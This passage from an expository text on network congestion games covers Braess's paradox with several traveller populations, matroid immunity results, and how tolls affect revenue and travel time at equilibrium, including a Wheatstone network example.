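With several populations, an improvement can do harm in a second way. Suppose one population chooses between road c and the combination of roads a and b. On its own, an improvement never harms this population. Now add one population that must use a and another that must use b. If a improves, the first population shifts towards a and b, and the cost to the users of b rises. Fisk's example has the same network, and read in reverse it shows this effect, with a fall in demand as the improvement. When demand from node a to node b falls from 4 to 1, the cost from b to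 c rises from 102 to 103. The general theorem therefore has an additional condition, which roughly requires that the demands of all populations act in the same direction within each connected block of resources.

The earlier paper *Matroids are Immune to Braess Paradox* characterised the systems that are immune however the populations' resources overlap. Only systems whose minimal strategies are the bases of a matroid have this property, and those strategies all have the same number of resources. Chen and colleagues fix the overlaps, which admits more systems, including the choice between c alone and a and b together.

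If a system is not immune, there is always a simple example of the paradox in which all demands equal 1, all costs are straight lines with positive slopes and positive values at zero flow, and the harmful improvement lowers the zero-flow cost of a single resource. Testing a large system may take a long time, because the number of strategy sets to check can grow exponentially. The theorem guarantees the paradox only for some costs and demands, so a system that fails the test need not show it for others. With the costs in the table above, for example, a free crossing does no harm at demands above 2.

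### Toll revenue

Toll revenue depends on flows as well as costs, so it can differ between equilibria. Let two parallel roads take constant times of 1 and 2, let demand be 2, and put a toll worth 1 on the first road. Each traveller then has cost 2 on either road, so every division of traffic is an equilibrium, but revenue can be anything from 0 to 2. Total travel time also varies, from 2 when everyone takes the first road to 4 when everyone takes the second. With tolls, a price of anarchy based only on travel time may therefore differ between equilibria.

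Anjos and Neto make the usual *optimistic* assumption that traffic settles on whichever equilibrium is best for the toll-setter. The assumption is harmless in the example because a toll slightly below 1 makes the first road strictly cheaper, so everyone takes it and the toll-setter earns almost 2 with certainty.

Revenue and total travel time are unique if each toll equals the delay that one more vehicle causes to others at the optimal flow. Such a toll is positive only on a link whose cost is rising at that flow. Since the link has the same cost in every equilibrium, it must also have the same traffic. In the Wheatstone network at demand 1, the tolls are 1/2 on each of e1 and e4. All three paths cost 2, and the only equilibrium divides traffic equally between p1 and p2. Total travel time falls from 2 to 3/2 and the tolls raise 1/2. Each traveller's total cost, including tolls, is still 2,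 so drivers gain only if the authority spends the revenue on them.
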